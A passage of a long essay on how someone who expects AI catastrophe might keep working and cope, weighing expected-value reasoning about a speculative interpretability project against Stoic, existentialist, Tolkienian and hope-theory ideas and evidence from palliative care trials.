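Suppose a researcher is developing a way to read an AI model's real aims from the numbers inside it, and thinks it has a 2% chance of ever working. She could instead improve an existing safety test, with a 60% chance of success, but she thinks her method would do a hundred times as much good if it worked. If the better test is worth one unit, working on the test has an expected value of 0.6 and working on the method has an expected value of 2. She should therefore carry on with the method unless its chance of working falls below 0.6%, even though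 she knows she will probably spend years on a failure.

### The Stoic archer

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC. The Stoics taught that virtue is the only good and is enough for a happy life. In *De Finibus* (45 BC; Loeb edition 1931), the Roman statesman Cicero has Cato the Younger explain what this means for a person's aims, using the example of a man trying to aim a spear or an arrow straight at a mark. The man's ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. Hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired".

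The Stoics called things like health and wealth "preferred", meaning that they are neither good nor bad but a sensible person chooses them over their opposites. Zeno compared them to ministers at a royal court, who rank just below the king. Cato insists on distinguishing them from their opposites because, if everything except virtue were completely indifferent, nobody would have a reason to choose one course over another and wisdom would have no function.

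Epictetus, a former slave who taught in the decades around AD 100, opens his *Handbook* by distinguishing what is up to us, which includes our judgements, desires and impulses to act, from what is not, which includes our bodies, property and reputations. He advises anyone who pursues something outside her control to do so "with reservation", which means building the possibility of failure into the intention. Seneca's example is a traveller who says that he will sail unless something happens. An AI safety researcher could likewise intend to learn to read a model's aims unless something prevents it. Something probably will, but if she meant that condition from the start, the failure doesn't thwart her intention.

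This attitude is demanding as well as calm. Cato says that agreeing to something false is more repugnant than anything else contrary to nature, so a Stoic can't tell herself that a 2% chance of success is 20% to feel better. She can't make just a token effort either. An archer who does everything he can to aim straight checks the wind, and a researcher who tries as hard runs small tests early and changes projects when the evidence warrants it.

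An old objection is that this attitude is insincere, since a Stoic who doesn't care whether she hits the target seems to have no reason to shoot. Sellars's *Stoicism and the Art of Archery* answers with Eugen Herrigel's account of learning archery from a Japanese master, in which the archer forgets about hitting the target and treats the art as a contest with himself. That is poor advice for an AI risk researcher. Herrigel had a master to correct him, but she can find out whether she is aiming well only by looking at her results. Cicero's archer is a better model in this respect because he still aims at the target.

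Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, had a sharper version of the objection, which Klein (2014) reconstructs in *Of Archery and Virtue*. Carneades said that every skill aims at something outside itself, as medicine aims at health, so if virtue is the skill of living, it must also be for the sake of something else. The Stoics then have to include health and the other things that accord with nature in happiness, or admit that they have two ultimate goods instead of one. In *De Finibus*, Cicero makes a similar point in his own voice, mocking the Stoics for denying that health is desirable while conceding that it may be chosen. Another speaker in that work, Marcus Piso, observes that the Stoics call pursuing the things that accord with nature desirable in itself even when the pursuit fails, though nobody has ever claimed this about pursuing pleasure.

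Klein thinks the Stoics had a good reply, which modern scholars have missed because they take the archer as a straightforward model of virtue. Cicero's archer is very unusual because his goal is only to aim well, and Klein reads the passage as an answer to Carneades. The Stoics' own comparisons were to dancing, acting and ball games. There is nothing valuable about a golf ball lying in a hole, but getting it there from 220 yards in one stroke may be splendid. Epictetus says that Socrates at his trial was like a man playing ball, where the ball was prison, exile, poison and the fate of his children, and he handled it in good form.

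The reply makes the Stoics consistent, but its implications are hard to accept when applied to AI risk. Nobody would mind if golf balls never went into holes, whereas the researcher's work makes sense only because human extinction would be terrible. On Klein's reading, a fully rational doctor does all she can to cure her patient without desiring the cure, because desiring it would rest on a false belief about what is good. A Stoic researcher would likewise have to try to avoid extinction without regarding it as an evil. Cato adds that the wise feel no fear or sorrow, since these are mistaken opinions. Yudkowsky, by contrast, says that if he regrets his planet's death then he regrets it. The Stoics also had comforting beliefs that most of his readers lack. They believed that a rational providence arranges the universe for the best, and many of them taught that the world periodically ends in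 fire and begins again.

The researcher can use an idea from Aristotle without believing any of this. Klein explains that Aristotle distinguished a skill's end from its function. The end of medicine is health, but its function is to promote health as far as possible, so a doctor can properly treat even a patient who can't recover. Likewise, the researcher can judge herself by how well she does the work and still badly want it to succeed, giving up only the Stoic promise that failure won't hurt.

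### Camus and revolt without hope

*The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942), by Albert Camus, considers whether life is worth living if it has no ultimate meaning. Camus called the human situation absurd because people demand reasons and find none in the world. One way to escape the absurd is suicide. Another is what he called philosophical suicide, in which a thinker such as Kierkegaard sees the absurdity clearly and then leaps to faith in God.

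Camus considers hope the most common evasion. He means both the hope of another life and the habit of living for some great idea that is supposed to give this life its meaning. Either lets a person stop looking at his actual condition. Camus recommends revolt instead, which he defines as "the certainty of a crushing fate, without the resignation that ought to accompany it". His hero is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a mountain forever and watch it roll back down. As Sisyphus walks down after the rock, he knows exactly what awaits him. Camus thinks this knowledge makes him superior to his fate, and concludes that "one must imagine Sisyphus happy".

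The researcher could apply much of this. She would admit the 98%, refuse to comfort herself by imagining a rescued world, and start Monday's experiment anyway. Camus would be suspicious of the glorious future that motivates Ladish. His suspicion is partly justified, because a person who believes that everything worthwhile will come after alignment is solved may treat the years before it as worthless. But Ladish acknowledges the grim odds too, and wanting a future he admits is unlikely doesn't mean he is hiding from the present.

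Sisyphus is also a bad model for her because his rock is certain to fall and he has no other task, whereas she has a small chance of success and an alternative project. Revolt would look the same whether her chance was 2%, 0.6% or zero, so it gives her no reason to switch projects at 0.6%. Camus's examples of people who live well with the absurd include a seducer, an actor and a conqueror, and he doesn't rank them by what they achieve. In "The Absurd" (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel called Camus's defiance romantic and slightly self-pitying. He argued that if nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, then that doesn't matter either, and irony is a better response than heroism.

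*The Plague* (1947) is more helpful. Dr Rieux, the main character, treats the sick in a quarantined Algerian city. When his friend Tarrou remarks that his victories will never last, Rieux agrees and calls the plague "a never ending defeat", but sees no reason to stop. He says he is motivated by common decency, which for him means doing his job. The narrator says that if the story must have a hero, it should be a municipal clerk who spends his evenings keeping statistics on the epidemic. An elderly colleague of Rieux's makes a serum, which fails to save the first child they try it on. It starts to work months later, around the time the epidemic fades for reasons nobody understands.

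Rieux doesn't need a final victory because each life he saves is worth saving, even if the plague comes back. Even someone certain of eventual extinction could reason the same way, since delaying a catastrophe by a year gives 8.3 billion people another year of life. This reasoning would push the researcher towards work that causes such delays, which might well include the modest safety test, and away from an all-or-nothing method. If she prefers that method, she has to justify it by its 2% chance of success.

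### Northern courage

A LessWrong reader answered the essay on working calmly at a hopeless task by quoting four lines from J. R. R. Tolkien's verse play *The Homecoming of Beorhtnoth Beorhthelm's Son* (1953). The first two call for a bolder heart and continue, "harder be purpose, more proud the spirit as our power lessens". They translate an old retainer's speech in *The Battle of Maldon*, an Old English poem about a defeat by Vikings in Essex in 991. The retainer is urging the survivors to fight on beside their dead lord. Tolkien added the other two lines, about doom coming and dark conquering.

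Readers of the essays have drawn on this tradition themselves. Under the 2022 post, one commenter copied out Dylan Thomas's "Do not go gentle into that good night". Others quoted a saying attributed to the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, Isaac Asimov's remark that a good fight has its own values even if it must end in defeat, and a speech from the television series *Babylon 5* about humans who fought on with knives and sticks when their guns ran out. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *stoicism and distributed responsibility in ai systems* quotes the Stoic Epictetus on what is up to us, but that post is about who is responsible for the actions of AI, not about doom. The essays resemble the work of the Stoics, Camus and the philosophers of hope, but this doesn't show that Yudkowsky, Soares or Ladish drew on any of them.

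Tolkien explained northern courage in his 1936 lecture on *Beowulf*. In Norse myth, the gods and their human allies will lose the last battle to the monsters. They fight on the right side anyway and, in a phrase Tolkien took from the scholar W. P. Ker, think that defeat is no refutation. Tolkien admired this because it separates who is right from who will win. A pessimist about AI can make the same distinction. If the AI companies build something fatal, the people who tried to stop them will still have been right, even though they failed.

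Tolkien also saw what was wrong with it. In *Maldon* the Vikings are stuck on the far side of a causeway that a few men can hold, and the English commander lets them cross so as to have a proper fight. In an essay printed with the play, Tolkien blames the commander's pride and calls the gesture too foolish to be heroic. He reserves his praise for the retainers, who had no say in the blunder and died out of loyalty. In the play, the character who speaks the famous lines is half dreaming, and his older companion tells him that they sound heathenish. Tolkien also complained in a 1941 letter that Hitler had perverted the noble northern spirit, and people fighting for terrible causes can show courage in defeat too.

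In the verse, resolve rises as strength falls. That attitude would help the researcher if her estimate had just dropped from 10% to 2%, because the method is still her best option and disappointment may tempt her to quit. At 0.3% it would harm her, because she ought to quit but would feel nobler for continuing as her chances got worse. The danger is greater if she runs a laboratory. When she spends only her own evenings on the method she is like a retainer, but with ten junior researchers on the project she is also their commander. She should then ask whether they have a better option, like holding the causeway, which people who love last stands can be slow to notice.

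### Hope that doesn't expect success

Václav Havel separated hope from the expectation of success. He gave the interviews in *Disturbing the Peace* (1986) as a dissident playwright under constant pressure from the Czechoslovak police, three years before he became president. He said hope is not the conviction that something will turn out well but "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out". His example was a petition that writers organised in the 1970s on behalf of political prisoners. It freed nobody, and some people dismissed such gestures as showing off. Havel replied that the prisoners had been glad of it, and that it had helped Czechs recover the nerve they later showed in the human rights movement Charter 77.

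His story ends happily, so it is a poor test of the definition. It also undercuts part of what he says, because he defended the petition by pointing to its results, though these were slower and less direct than its organisers had asked for. The researcher's method could have similar value even if it fails, because she may show others that the approach is a dead end or train a student who does better. But if everyone dies, these benefits are lost too, and it is doubtful whether work meant only to prevent extinction "makes sense" whether or not it helps. Someone who thinks it does has probably found another reason for the work, such as honesty or solidarity with the people who are trying.

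Terry Eagleton, a literary critic, is stricter in *Hope Without Optimism* (2015). He regards optimism as a quirk of temperament, no more to a person's credit than any other inborn trait. Someone with genuine hope, by contrast, should be able to point to the features of the situation that make it credible. The researcher has hope in Eagleton's sense if she can say what her 2% is based on, for example that the method already works on small models and might carry over to large ones, but not if she can only say that there is always a chance.

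Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, a people of the northern Plains. Plenty Coups told a biographer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened". Lear takes him literally. Crow life had consisted of hunting and war, and once both were impossible, the acts that had counted as brave or successful no longer existed. As a boy Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and a storm felled every tree but one, the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The tribe's elders took the dream as advice, and Plenty Coups led his people into farming, schooling and alliance with the United States. They kept part of their land. Lear calls Plenty Coups's hope radical because he was committed to something good coming without yet being able to conceive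 what it would be.

Critics may reply that an alliance with the conqueror looks wise mainly in comparison with what happened to other peoples. The larger difficulty in applying radical hope to AI doom is that the Crow survived, so somebody was left to find out what a good life would be after the buffalo. Radical hope therefore suits the milder half of the definition of doom, in which humanity lives on without power over its future, and offers nothing if nobody survives. It somewhat resembles Yudkowsky's advice to be ready for a miracle that nobody can foresee, but he hopes for an unforeseen way to reach a goal he already understands, while Plenty Coups had to wait for a new understanding of the goal.

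### Telling hope from despair

Analytic philosophers in the 1960s, among them R. S. Downie and J. P. Day, defined hoping for something as wanting it and believing that it is possible but not certain. By that definition, the researcher hopes the method will work, since she wants it to and thinks it has a 2% chance.

*The Value of Climate Despair* (Menges and Altehenger, 2025) describes despair as an intense, painful emotion in which a person wants something and thinks it very unlikely or impossible. It usually saps the will to act. The researcher's desire and her belief about the odds can therefore accompany despair as well as hope. Hope must involve more than wanting something and believing it possible, since a person in despair can do both. The film *The Shawshank Redemption* has become a standard example. Andy and Red, both serving life sentences, would love to be free and know how unlikely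 it is, but Andy hopes and Red tells him that hope is dangerous.

In "The Value of Hope" (1999), Luc Bovens argued that hope also involves mental imaging, or spending time picturing what it would be like to get what one wants. He thinks this has benefits beyond pleasure, since people picturing one goal may discover others worth having. But people in despair also picture what they want, sometimes all day, and for them doing so is part of the pain. Research on mental contrasting gives another reason for caution, because people who pictured a goal they thought unlikely and then the obstacle to it became less committed to the goal.

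Philip Pettit's "Hope and Its Place in Mind" (2004) compares hope with precaution. A cautious person may plan as though a disaster were likely while believing that it isn't. Similarly, a person with substantial hope resolves to act as if a good outcome had a good chance, without changing her belief, so that she doesn't lose heart with each piece of bad news. This explains how hope steadies people, but it is dangerous for the researcher. If she plans as though her method had a 50% chance, it looks worth 50 units against 0.6 for the safety test, and she will keep working on it long after she should have switched. Yudkowsky objects to something similar in people who adopt a comfortable improbability. Pettit could answer that she should use the real figure to choose the project and the pretence only to keep up her morale, but it is unclear whether anyone can keep the two apart for years.

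In *How We Hope* (2014), Adrienne Martin argues that people can differ in hope without disagreeing about the odds. She imagines two cancer patients who enter a trial of a drug that has a tiny chance of curing them. They have an equally strong desire to live and agree about the chance of a cure. One enters mainly to help future patients, while the other says that the chance of a cure keeps her going. Martin argues that the hopeful patient treats the small probability as good enough to permit hopeful plans, thoughts and feelings, and treats the attraction of the outcome as a reason to have them. Red refuses to do this, though he could agree with Andy about the odds.

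Martin's version fits the essays best, because a person can hope this way and still follow the rule that beliefs should aim only at truth. The researcher says "2%" to anyone who asks, and lets herself imagine the day the method works. Some will think this too permissive, because if the permission requires no minimum odds, a person could give it to herself at one in a billion. Martin accepts something like this, since she thinks the permission depends on practical considerations, including whether hoping serves the person's other ends. So the researcher should withdraw it if hoping starts to keep her awake or stop her from looking at the alternative project.

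Philosophers disagree about whether a person can hope and despair of the same thing at once. Menges and Altehenger cite some who say that despair rules out hope and one who says that it presupposes hope. They defend despair without recommending it, arguing that it can accurately register how bad things are and give a person a "reflective break" in which to rearrange her values and look for new strategies. It is plausible that this holds for the researcher too, and that a bad month in which she stops and then asks whether the method was ever the right project could be worth more than a year of steady cheerfulness.

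### Resolving to succeed at long odds

None of this settles what she may believe about her own success once she has decided to go on. In "Grit" (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul point out that people often give up on long projects because setbacks make them lose confidence, and that these setbacks are real evidence that they will fail. They think a person who stays confident anyway need not be irrational. Evidence seldom dictates exactly how far to change one's mind, and reasonable people differ in how much of it they want before they reconsider. Someone engaged in a difficult project may reasonably revise her expectations more slowly than a detached observer would, because people who reconsider after every disappointment finish very little.

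This permission is narrow. For example, if a workable method would fail an experiment 40% of the time and an unworkable one 80% of the time, each failure halves the odds that the method is workable.

| Failed experiments | Chance that the method works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.25% |

She should switch to the safety test after the second failure, when the chance drops below 0.6%. If she waits for four failures before reconsidering, she will be relying on a badly outdated estimate. A reader trained on LessWrong would say that there is no room for such a threshold, since each result should change the estimate by a definite amount. Morton and Paul's permission applies when those amounts are uncertain. She may not know whether a workable method would fail 40% of the time or 70%, and if it is 70%, two failures leave the chance at about 1.5% and she should carry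 on. She can then show grit by favoring the more hopeful estimate, as long as some result would make her stop, and it helps to write that result down before running the experiment.

Morton and Paul also argue that grit is riskier for people in poverty, because learning late that they were wrong does them more harm. The researcher may have savings, but if dangerous systems are a few years away and few people are working on the problem, the field is short of time, and learning late that an approach was wrong would be similarly harmful.

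Berislav Marušić, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), defends the bolder claim that people should settle whether they will keep a difficult commitment by asking what they have reason to do, rather than by looking up the statistics. People marry knowing how many marriages end in divorce, and smokers resolve to quit knowing that most attempts fail. If they believe they will succeed, they seem to be ignoring the evidence, but if they don't, their vow seems insincere. Marušić, drawing on Sartre, answers that whether they succeed is partly up to them. On his view, someone who predicts her own failure from the failure rate is treating her future conduct as if it were out of her control, and excusing herself. The statistics still matter because they show how hard the commitment will be to keep and how carefully she needs to prepare.

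The researcher can therefore resolve to do the work, but she can't resolve that her method will succeed, since that depends mostly on what happens inside a neural network. Suppose her 2% chance of success combines a 20% chance that she sticks with a gruelling five-year programme and a 10% chance that the method works if she does. On Marušić's view, she should treat finishing the programme as something to decide rather than predict. If she sincerely decides to finish, she is entitled to believe that she will, and from her perspective her chance of success is then 10%.

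A funder who has watched four out of five such programmes collapse will still use 2%, and the difference can change the decision. If a finished method had a 1% chance of working instead of 10%, the project would be worth 1 unit to the researcher, who takes finishing as settled, but only 0.2 to the funder. The researcher would carry on, while the funder would pay for the safety test instead. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a similar case in 1986, in which Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book but will never get round to writing the review. They concluded that he should turn the job down. Marušić's defenders can say that this lets him use his own laziness as an excuse, though his editor still needs someone to write the review.

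Yudkowsky's trick for getting out of bed changes his plan without changing his prediction, which suggests that the researcher may not need all of Marušić's view. She can likewise decide to finish the five years, act on that decision each morning, and give the funder both figures. Marušić would also allow her to believe that she will finish, but that belief adds little on the days when she is working. It might matter more on bad days, when a 20% chance of finishing makes it easier to stop.

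## The comparison with a terminal diagnosis

Someone who decides to keep working still has to live through the years before anyone knows the outcome. Ruby compares those years to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that the patients are himself, his family and everybody else. They have a small and uncertain number of years left, no known treatment works, and survival would be a surprise.

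Doctors and psychologists have spent decades studying people with little time left, and have tested ways of helping them in randomised trials. How much of this research is useful to people who expect AI doom depends on how good Ruby's comparison is.

### Ruby's two guides

Ruby wrote *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* in April 2022 for people who had, in effect, just received the diagnosis. He urged them to form their own estimates and avoid rash action, and told them they might have to wait before they could contribute. He also warned them about the "unilateralist's curse": if many people can each take a risky step that affects everyone, whoever is most over-optimistic about it will probably take it. Even the most worried people expected to have years rather than weeks, so nobody had to act at once.

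In 2025 he still thought this was good advice, but it didn't help much with the weight of expecting to lose everything within a decade or two. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* he asks what to believe, do, pay attention to and feel.

He keeps to his rules against believing comforting falsehoods and against looking away from doom. He thinks humanity is in danger because so many people believe whatever is convenient, and he doubts that someone who never thinks about doom is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it.

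He divides the good things in life into those a person can "harvest" now and those they can "sow" for later. Most of the expected value lies in the future, but he wants people to harvest some good things now because they can't work well without any pleasure, the future may never come, and a person who enjoys nothing may forget what the work is for. He asks whether someone who had lost $999,000 of their million dollars in a fire would burn the last thousand.

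His advice on feelings is his own version of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy. He makes room for the dread without accepting its cause, which he still wants to change. He may enjoy dinner slightly less because he is thinking about doom, but he eats it anyway. He finds that the dread often recedes when he stops fighting it.

Ruby's grief differs from that of most patients in two ways. He had expected technology to let people live for thousands of years, so he is mourning a future that most people never thought they had. He had also become a father the year before and doesn't know whether his daughter will live to be a teenager. His wife wrote the baby a letter saying that they might not be able to give her a good world but hoped to give her a good childhood.

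### A disputed prognosis

One reader of the guide put the chance of doom above 99%. They thought that most people can't follow the arguments, that governments handle even familiar disasters badly, and that the economy rewards the progress that creates the danger. They also suspected that doom would have come only a few years later if OpenAI had never existed. Ruby's estimate was 90–95%, and he thought another 50 years to prepare would have made him more hopeful.

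The reader explained that the 99% assumed the default course of events, and that preventing doom would take measures far outside current politics, such as a worldwide ban on AI research. Someone else still objected that a list of obstacles can't justify 99%, and that other well-known pessimists don't claim so much. But the reader's explanation brings the figure closer to Ruby's. Suppose doom is 99% likely without such measures and 50% likely with them, and governments have a 10% chance of adopting them. The overall risk is then about 94%, which is within Ruby's range.

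Whether the chance of AI catastrophe is 95% or 99% hardly affects how anyone should spend their free time. It matters more for work on AI risk, because at 95% there is five times as much chance of survival to protect.

Another reader rejected the comparison with cancer, arguing that nobody has seen a superintelligence, there is nothing like a physical law to calculate from, and experts are nowhere near a consensus. For these reasons, the reader couldn't understand any estimate above 80%. A partial answer came up in a different exchange. If you think a tasty drink is 90% likely to be poison, you will act on that belief even though the number is subjective. The belief is a good reason not to drink it, but that doesn't show 90% was a sensible estimate.

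One commenter thought the guide itself sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with the writer repeatedly going over the reasons for doom in the hope that one more insight would change how he felt. The standard treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what they fear without performing their usual rituals. Ruby also recommends it for people who can think about nothing but doom, and would expose them to their feelings about it. The commenter instead suggested spending a few minutes in private entertaining the thought that p(doom) is close to zero. This could help people who keep rechecking the arguments, and it needn't make their beliefs less accurate if they treat it as an exercise and not as evidence.

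### What people hear in "death with dignity"

"Death with dignity" usually means assisted dying. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which voters approved in 1994, lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to adults who ask for them and are likely to die within six months. These patients expect to die soon whatever they do, and want some control over when and how. Yudkowsky used the phrase for people who were still trying to survive, but given its usual meaning, it isn't surprising that Ladish heard resignation in it.

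Readers drew very different conclusions in the comments on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*. One long-time reader without technical training took dying with dignity to mean quitting their job and borrowing money to rush through a machine learning degree. Someone replied that they should quit their job, "say bollocks to it all", and enjoy the sunshine while they could. Others pointed out that training grants were available and that plenty of useful work didn't require a degree.

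Palliative care has a similar problem with its name. It treats a seriously ill person's pain and distress and helps them make decisions, and patients can have it alongside treatment meant to prolong life. But according to *A parallel-group randomized clinical trial of individually tailored, multidisciplinary, palliative rehabilitation*, many patients and caregivers associate it with hopelessness and giving up, so many patients receive it late.

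MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, renamed its palliative care service "supportive care". Shalini Dalal and colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of patients the service saw then rose by 41%, from 1,950 to 2,751, and that outpatients came earlier in their illness. Other changes at the hospital may explain part of the difference. Still, this is better evidence than anyone has about the essays, and it supports Ladish's view that the name of a sensible approach can put people off it.

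### Early palliative care

Temel, Greer and colleagues (2010), in *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, tested whether starting palliative care early helps patients. They recruited 151 people at a Boston hospital within eight weeks of diagnosis, when patients with this cancer typically had less than a year to live. All received the usual cancer treatment. A random half also saw a palliative care doctor or nurse within three weeks of enrolling and at least monthly after that, while the others saw the palliative team only if someone asked for it.

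| Outcome | Usual care | Early palliative care |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life at 12 weeks (0–136, higher is better) | 91.5 | 98.0 |
| Symptoms of depression at 12 weeks | 38% | 16% |
| Symptoms of anxiety at 12 weeks | 30% | 25% |
| Aggressive care near death | 54% | 33% |
| Median survival | 8.9 months | 11.6 months |

Temel and colleagues counted care as aggressive if a patient had chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, entered hospice only in the last three days, or never entered hospice. The difference in anxiety between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Patients knew which group they were in, and no comparison group received the same amount of attention from somebody else, so company may explain part of the benefit.

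The survival result attracted the most notice, but Land (2011) pointed out that the trial was too small to measure survival and wasn't designed to. The evidence since then is mixed. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* reports that in a later trial, ENABLE III, 63% of patients who began palliative care early were alive after a year, compared with 48% of those who began three months later. A 2017 Cochrane review of seven trials with 1,614 patients found a small improvement in quality of life, about 0.27 standard deviations, and no clear effect on survival.

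For people who expect AI doom, a second analysis of the Boston trial, published in 2011, is more interesting than the first. At the start, about a third of the patients wrongly believed that their cancer was curable. Over the following months, 82.5% of the palliative care group kept or developed an accurate view of their prognosis, compared with 59.6% of the others. The palliative care group was therefore both less depressed and better informed. This doesn't prove that knowing the truth improved anyone's mood, because these patients were also getting help with pain, breathlessness and decisions. But it is evidence against the fear that people can keep up their spirits only by misjudging the odds.

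### Dignity therapy

Doctors who care for the dying also use the word "dignity", but in a different sense from Yudkowsky's or Oregon's. The Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov built a model of what gives dying patients a sense of dignity. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* lists the model's themes, which include pride, hopefulness, keeping one's roles, and generativity (having something to pass on to the next generation).

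Dignity therapy puts this into practice in a few meetings over a week or so. A therapist asks when the patient felt most alive, what they are proudest of, what they still need to say to the people they love, and what lessons they would like to pass on. The interview takes about an hour. The therapist has it transcribed and edited, reads it back to the patient for corrections, and gives them the final text to leave to whomever they choose.

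Of the first 100 patients to receive dignity therapy, 76% reported a greater sense of dignity and 47% a stronger will to live, but there was no comparison group. *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* (2011) reports a later randomized trial by Chochinov and colleagues of 441 patients in Canada, the United States and Australia, all with a prognosis of six months or less. Patients received dignity therapy, standard palliative care, or the same number of meetings with a nurse who talked only about the illness and its symptoms. The three groups did not differ significantly on standard measures of distress, including depression, anxiety and spiritual wellbeing.

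When asked afterwards about their experience, patients who had dignity therapy were more likely than the others to say that their treatment had helped them, increased their sense of dignity and would help their families. They knew which treatment they had received, and gratitude for it may have affected their answers. The dignity therapy group also lost 35% of its patients before the end of the study, compared with 21% in each of the other groups, mostly because people died or became too ill.

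One reason for the null result may be that most of the patients weren't very distressed, which left little to improve. A later trial, *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing*, accepted only patients with significant distress. Distress stayed level in those who had the therapy and rose in those who didn't, but the trial had only 68 patients. *Engaging Mortality*, a trial with 579 cancer patients, found that the therapy raised scores on a measure of its effect on dignity by about two points on a 28-point range, and noted that its effects on symptoms have been inconsistent. The therapy probably gives dying people something they value but does little to relieve despair.

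Dignity therapy is unrelated to the odds of survival, but like Yudkowsky's scheme, it gives people who expect to die something they can still accomplish. Unlike dignity points, the therapy has a task that patients can finish and a tangible result.

### Planning for death while living

Gary Rodin and his colleagues in Toronto call the ability to face approaching death and stay engaged with life "double awareness". For example, a woman with advanced cancer might choose a guardian for her children in the morning and plant bulbs in the afternoon, although she may not see them flower. She couldn't enjoy the time she has left if she thought only about death, but she has to think about it to choose a guardian.

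Rodin's team developed a therapy called Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM), partly to strengthen this ability. In three to six sessions over three to six months, patients discuss their symptoms and medical care, changes in themselves and their relationships, what gives their lives meaning, and their hopes and fears about the future. In a trial published in 2018, 305 patients with advanced cancer received usual care, either alone or with CALM. The CALM group scored 1.09 points lower on a 27-point depression scale after three months and 1.29 points lower after six. They also felt better prepared for the end of life. These benefits are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the difference may come from having someone to talk to, since the other group had no comparable conversations.

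Doctors can encourage the same attitude without formal therapy. In 2003 Anthony Back, Robert Arnold and Timothy Quill advised them to tell patients to "hope for the best, and prepare for the worst". They thought doctors too often treated these as alternatives, so that a patient who hoped for a cure never got round to writing a will. A doctor can instead say that she hopes the new drug works and then ask what the patient would want if it didn't, which he can answer without lowering his hopes.

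This helps explain how someone could read both Ladish and Yudkowsky without choosing between them. But people can hope for the best without planning as if it will happen. A patient who sells his house to pay for a drug with a 1% chance of working, for example, has hoped without preparing for the drug to fail.

The five stages are the best-known idea about facing death, but the evidence for them is weak. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described the stages (denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) in *On Death and Dying* (1969), based on her interviews with dying patients, and people later applied them to the bereaved. In 2007, Paul Maciejewski and colleagues tested a version of the theory on 233 bereaved people in Connecticut. The feelings peaked in roughly the predicted order, but acceptance was the most common response from the first month on, and the strongest painful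 feeling was yearning, which isn't one of the five stages. It's also hard to predict one person's grief from group averages, and other researchers have warned that the stages can make bereaved people think they are grieving incorrectly. So a person who is calm about AI doom hasn't necessarily skipped a stage, and a person can become angry again after two years of calm without having gone backwards.

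### Where the comparison fails

Doctors often misjudge how long terminally ill patients will live, but they are very reliable in judging that those patients are dying. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) asked doctors how long 468 hospice patients would live. Only 20% of the predictions came within a third of the actual time, and on average the doctors overestimated survival about fivefold. But they were right that the patients were dying, and half were dead within 24 days. Doctors can judge this because they have seen the same diseases kill many thousands of people. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no comparable record to draw on, because nobody has seen a civilisation build a superintelligence.

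Experts also disagree much more about AI than doctors do about a terminal diagnosis. If one oncologist gave you a 95% chance of dying from a tumour and the typical oncologist gave you 5%, your diagnosis would be frightening and disputed but not terminal, and you would want to know why they disagreed before planning for your death. A commenter on *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* argued that someone who puts the chance of doom at 20%, 30% or even 50% can still be positive, and that the situation resembles a terminal illness only at much higher odds. People with those lower estimates are more like patients facing a dangerous operation.

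The comparison is more accurate about how little one person can do. Ruby allows his imaginary relative a slim chance of finding or inventing an experimental cure, which is about as much influence as most people have over AI. But AI doom would happen only if people kept building the systems that caused it, whereas agreement can't stop a tumour. Ruby complains that the world is doomed merely because people were "incapable of not doing something". He may be too pessimistic, since companies have at least paused some of their work.

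A dying woman who refuses another round of chemotherapy gives up a small chance for herself and avoids much suffering. A researcher who stops working on AI risk also gives up a small chance, but for 8.3 billion people. The Boston patients who had less aggressive care lived at least as long, but that finding shouldn't reassure the researcher. Chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life can harm the patient, whereas ordinary safety research seldom harms humanity.

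The greatest difference is that a dying patient can expect other people to live on. Most of the questions in dignity therapy ask what the patient wants to leave to them, and if everyone dies, there will be nobody to read the answers. Ruby says that he can't even have the satisfaction of knowing that the people and things he cares about will continue. Unlike a dying mother who worries about leaving her child, he worries about losing his daughter. His letter to her can't be a legacy in the usual way, but she may still read it as a child and know that her parents loved her. If doom means permanent disempowerment and not extinction, people would survive, and more of the therapy would make sense.

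One reader of the guide tried to discuss doom with two married friends, but the wife refused because it was too stressful. The reader's parents didn't understand AI, and the reader was reluctant to see a therapist for fear of frightening the therapist. This is lonelier than most terminal illness, where the family usually believes the diagnosis too, and a palliative care nurse can stay calm at the bedside partly because she isn't dying of the same disease.

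### What carries over

The parts of palliative care that depend on a sure prognosis, or on people who will outlive the patient, mostly don't apply to people who fear AI doom. The size of its benefits for cancer patients doesn't carry over either, because much of the benefit comes from treating physical symptoms, and people who fear AI doom are usually in good health.

The idea that a person can know the worst and still live well does apply to AI risk, because it doesn't depend on anyone surviving or on the outcome being certain. Temel's patients came closest to showing it. A worried researcher could reasonably arrange support early, as these patients did, while she is still working well, rather than waiting until she can't get up in the morning.

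She could also borrow from a newer, simpler version of palliative care. *Highlights of ASCO 2024*, a summary of a cancer conference, describes a trial in which 507 patients saw the palliative team either every four weeks or, after the first visit, only when their treatment changed or they had been in hospital. The second schedule roughly halved the average number of visits over 24 weeks, from 4.70 to 2.44, and the full results showed that quality of life was no worse. Someone who reconsiders every night whether we are doomed might likewise do so only when something important has changed, such as after a major incident or a new treaty. No one has tested this on people who fear AI, but trying it would take them little effort.

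Preparing for the worst is harder to apply to AI risk. The Boston patients could record whether they wanted doctors to resuscitate them, and those who had early palliative care were more likely to have done so (53% against 28%). Almost no paperwork helps someone prepare for extinction. The remaining preparations are mostly what Ruby calls harvesting, such as visiting one's parents this year instead of next, and those choices are good even if the world survives.

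### Climate writers who accepted collapse

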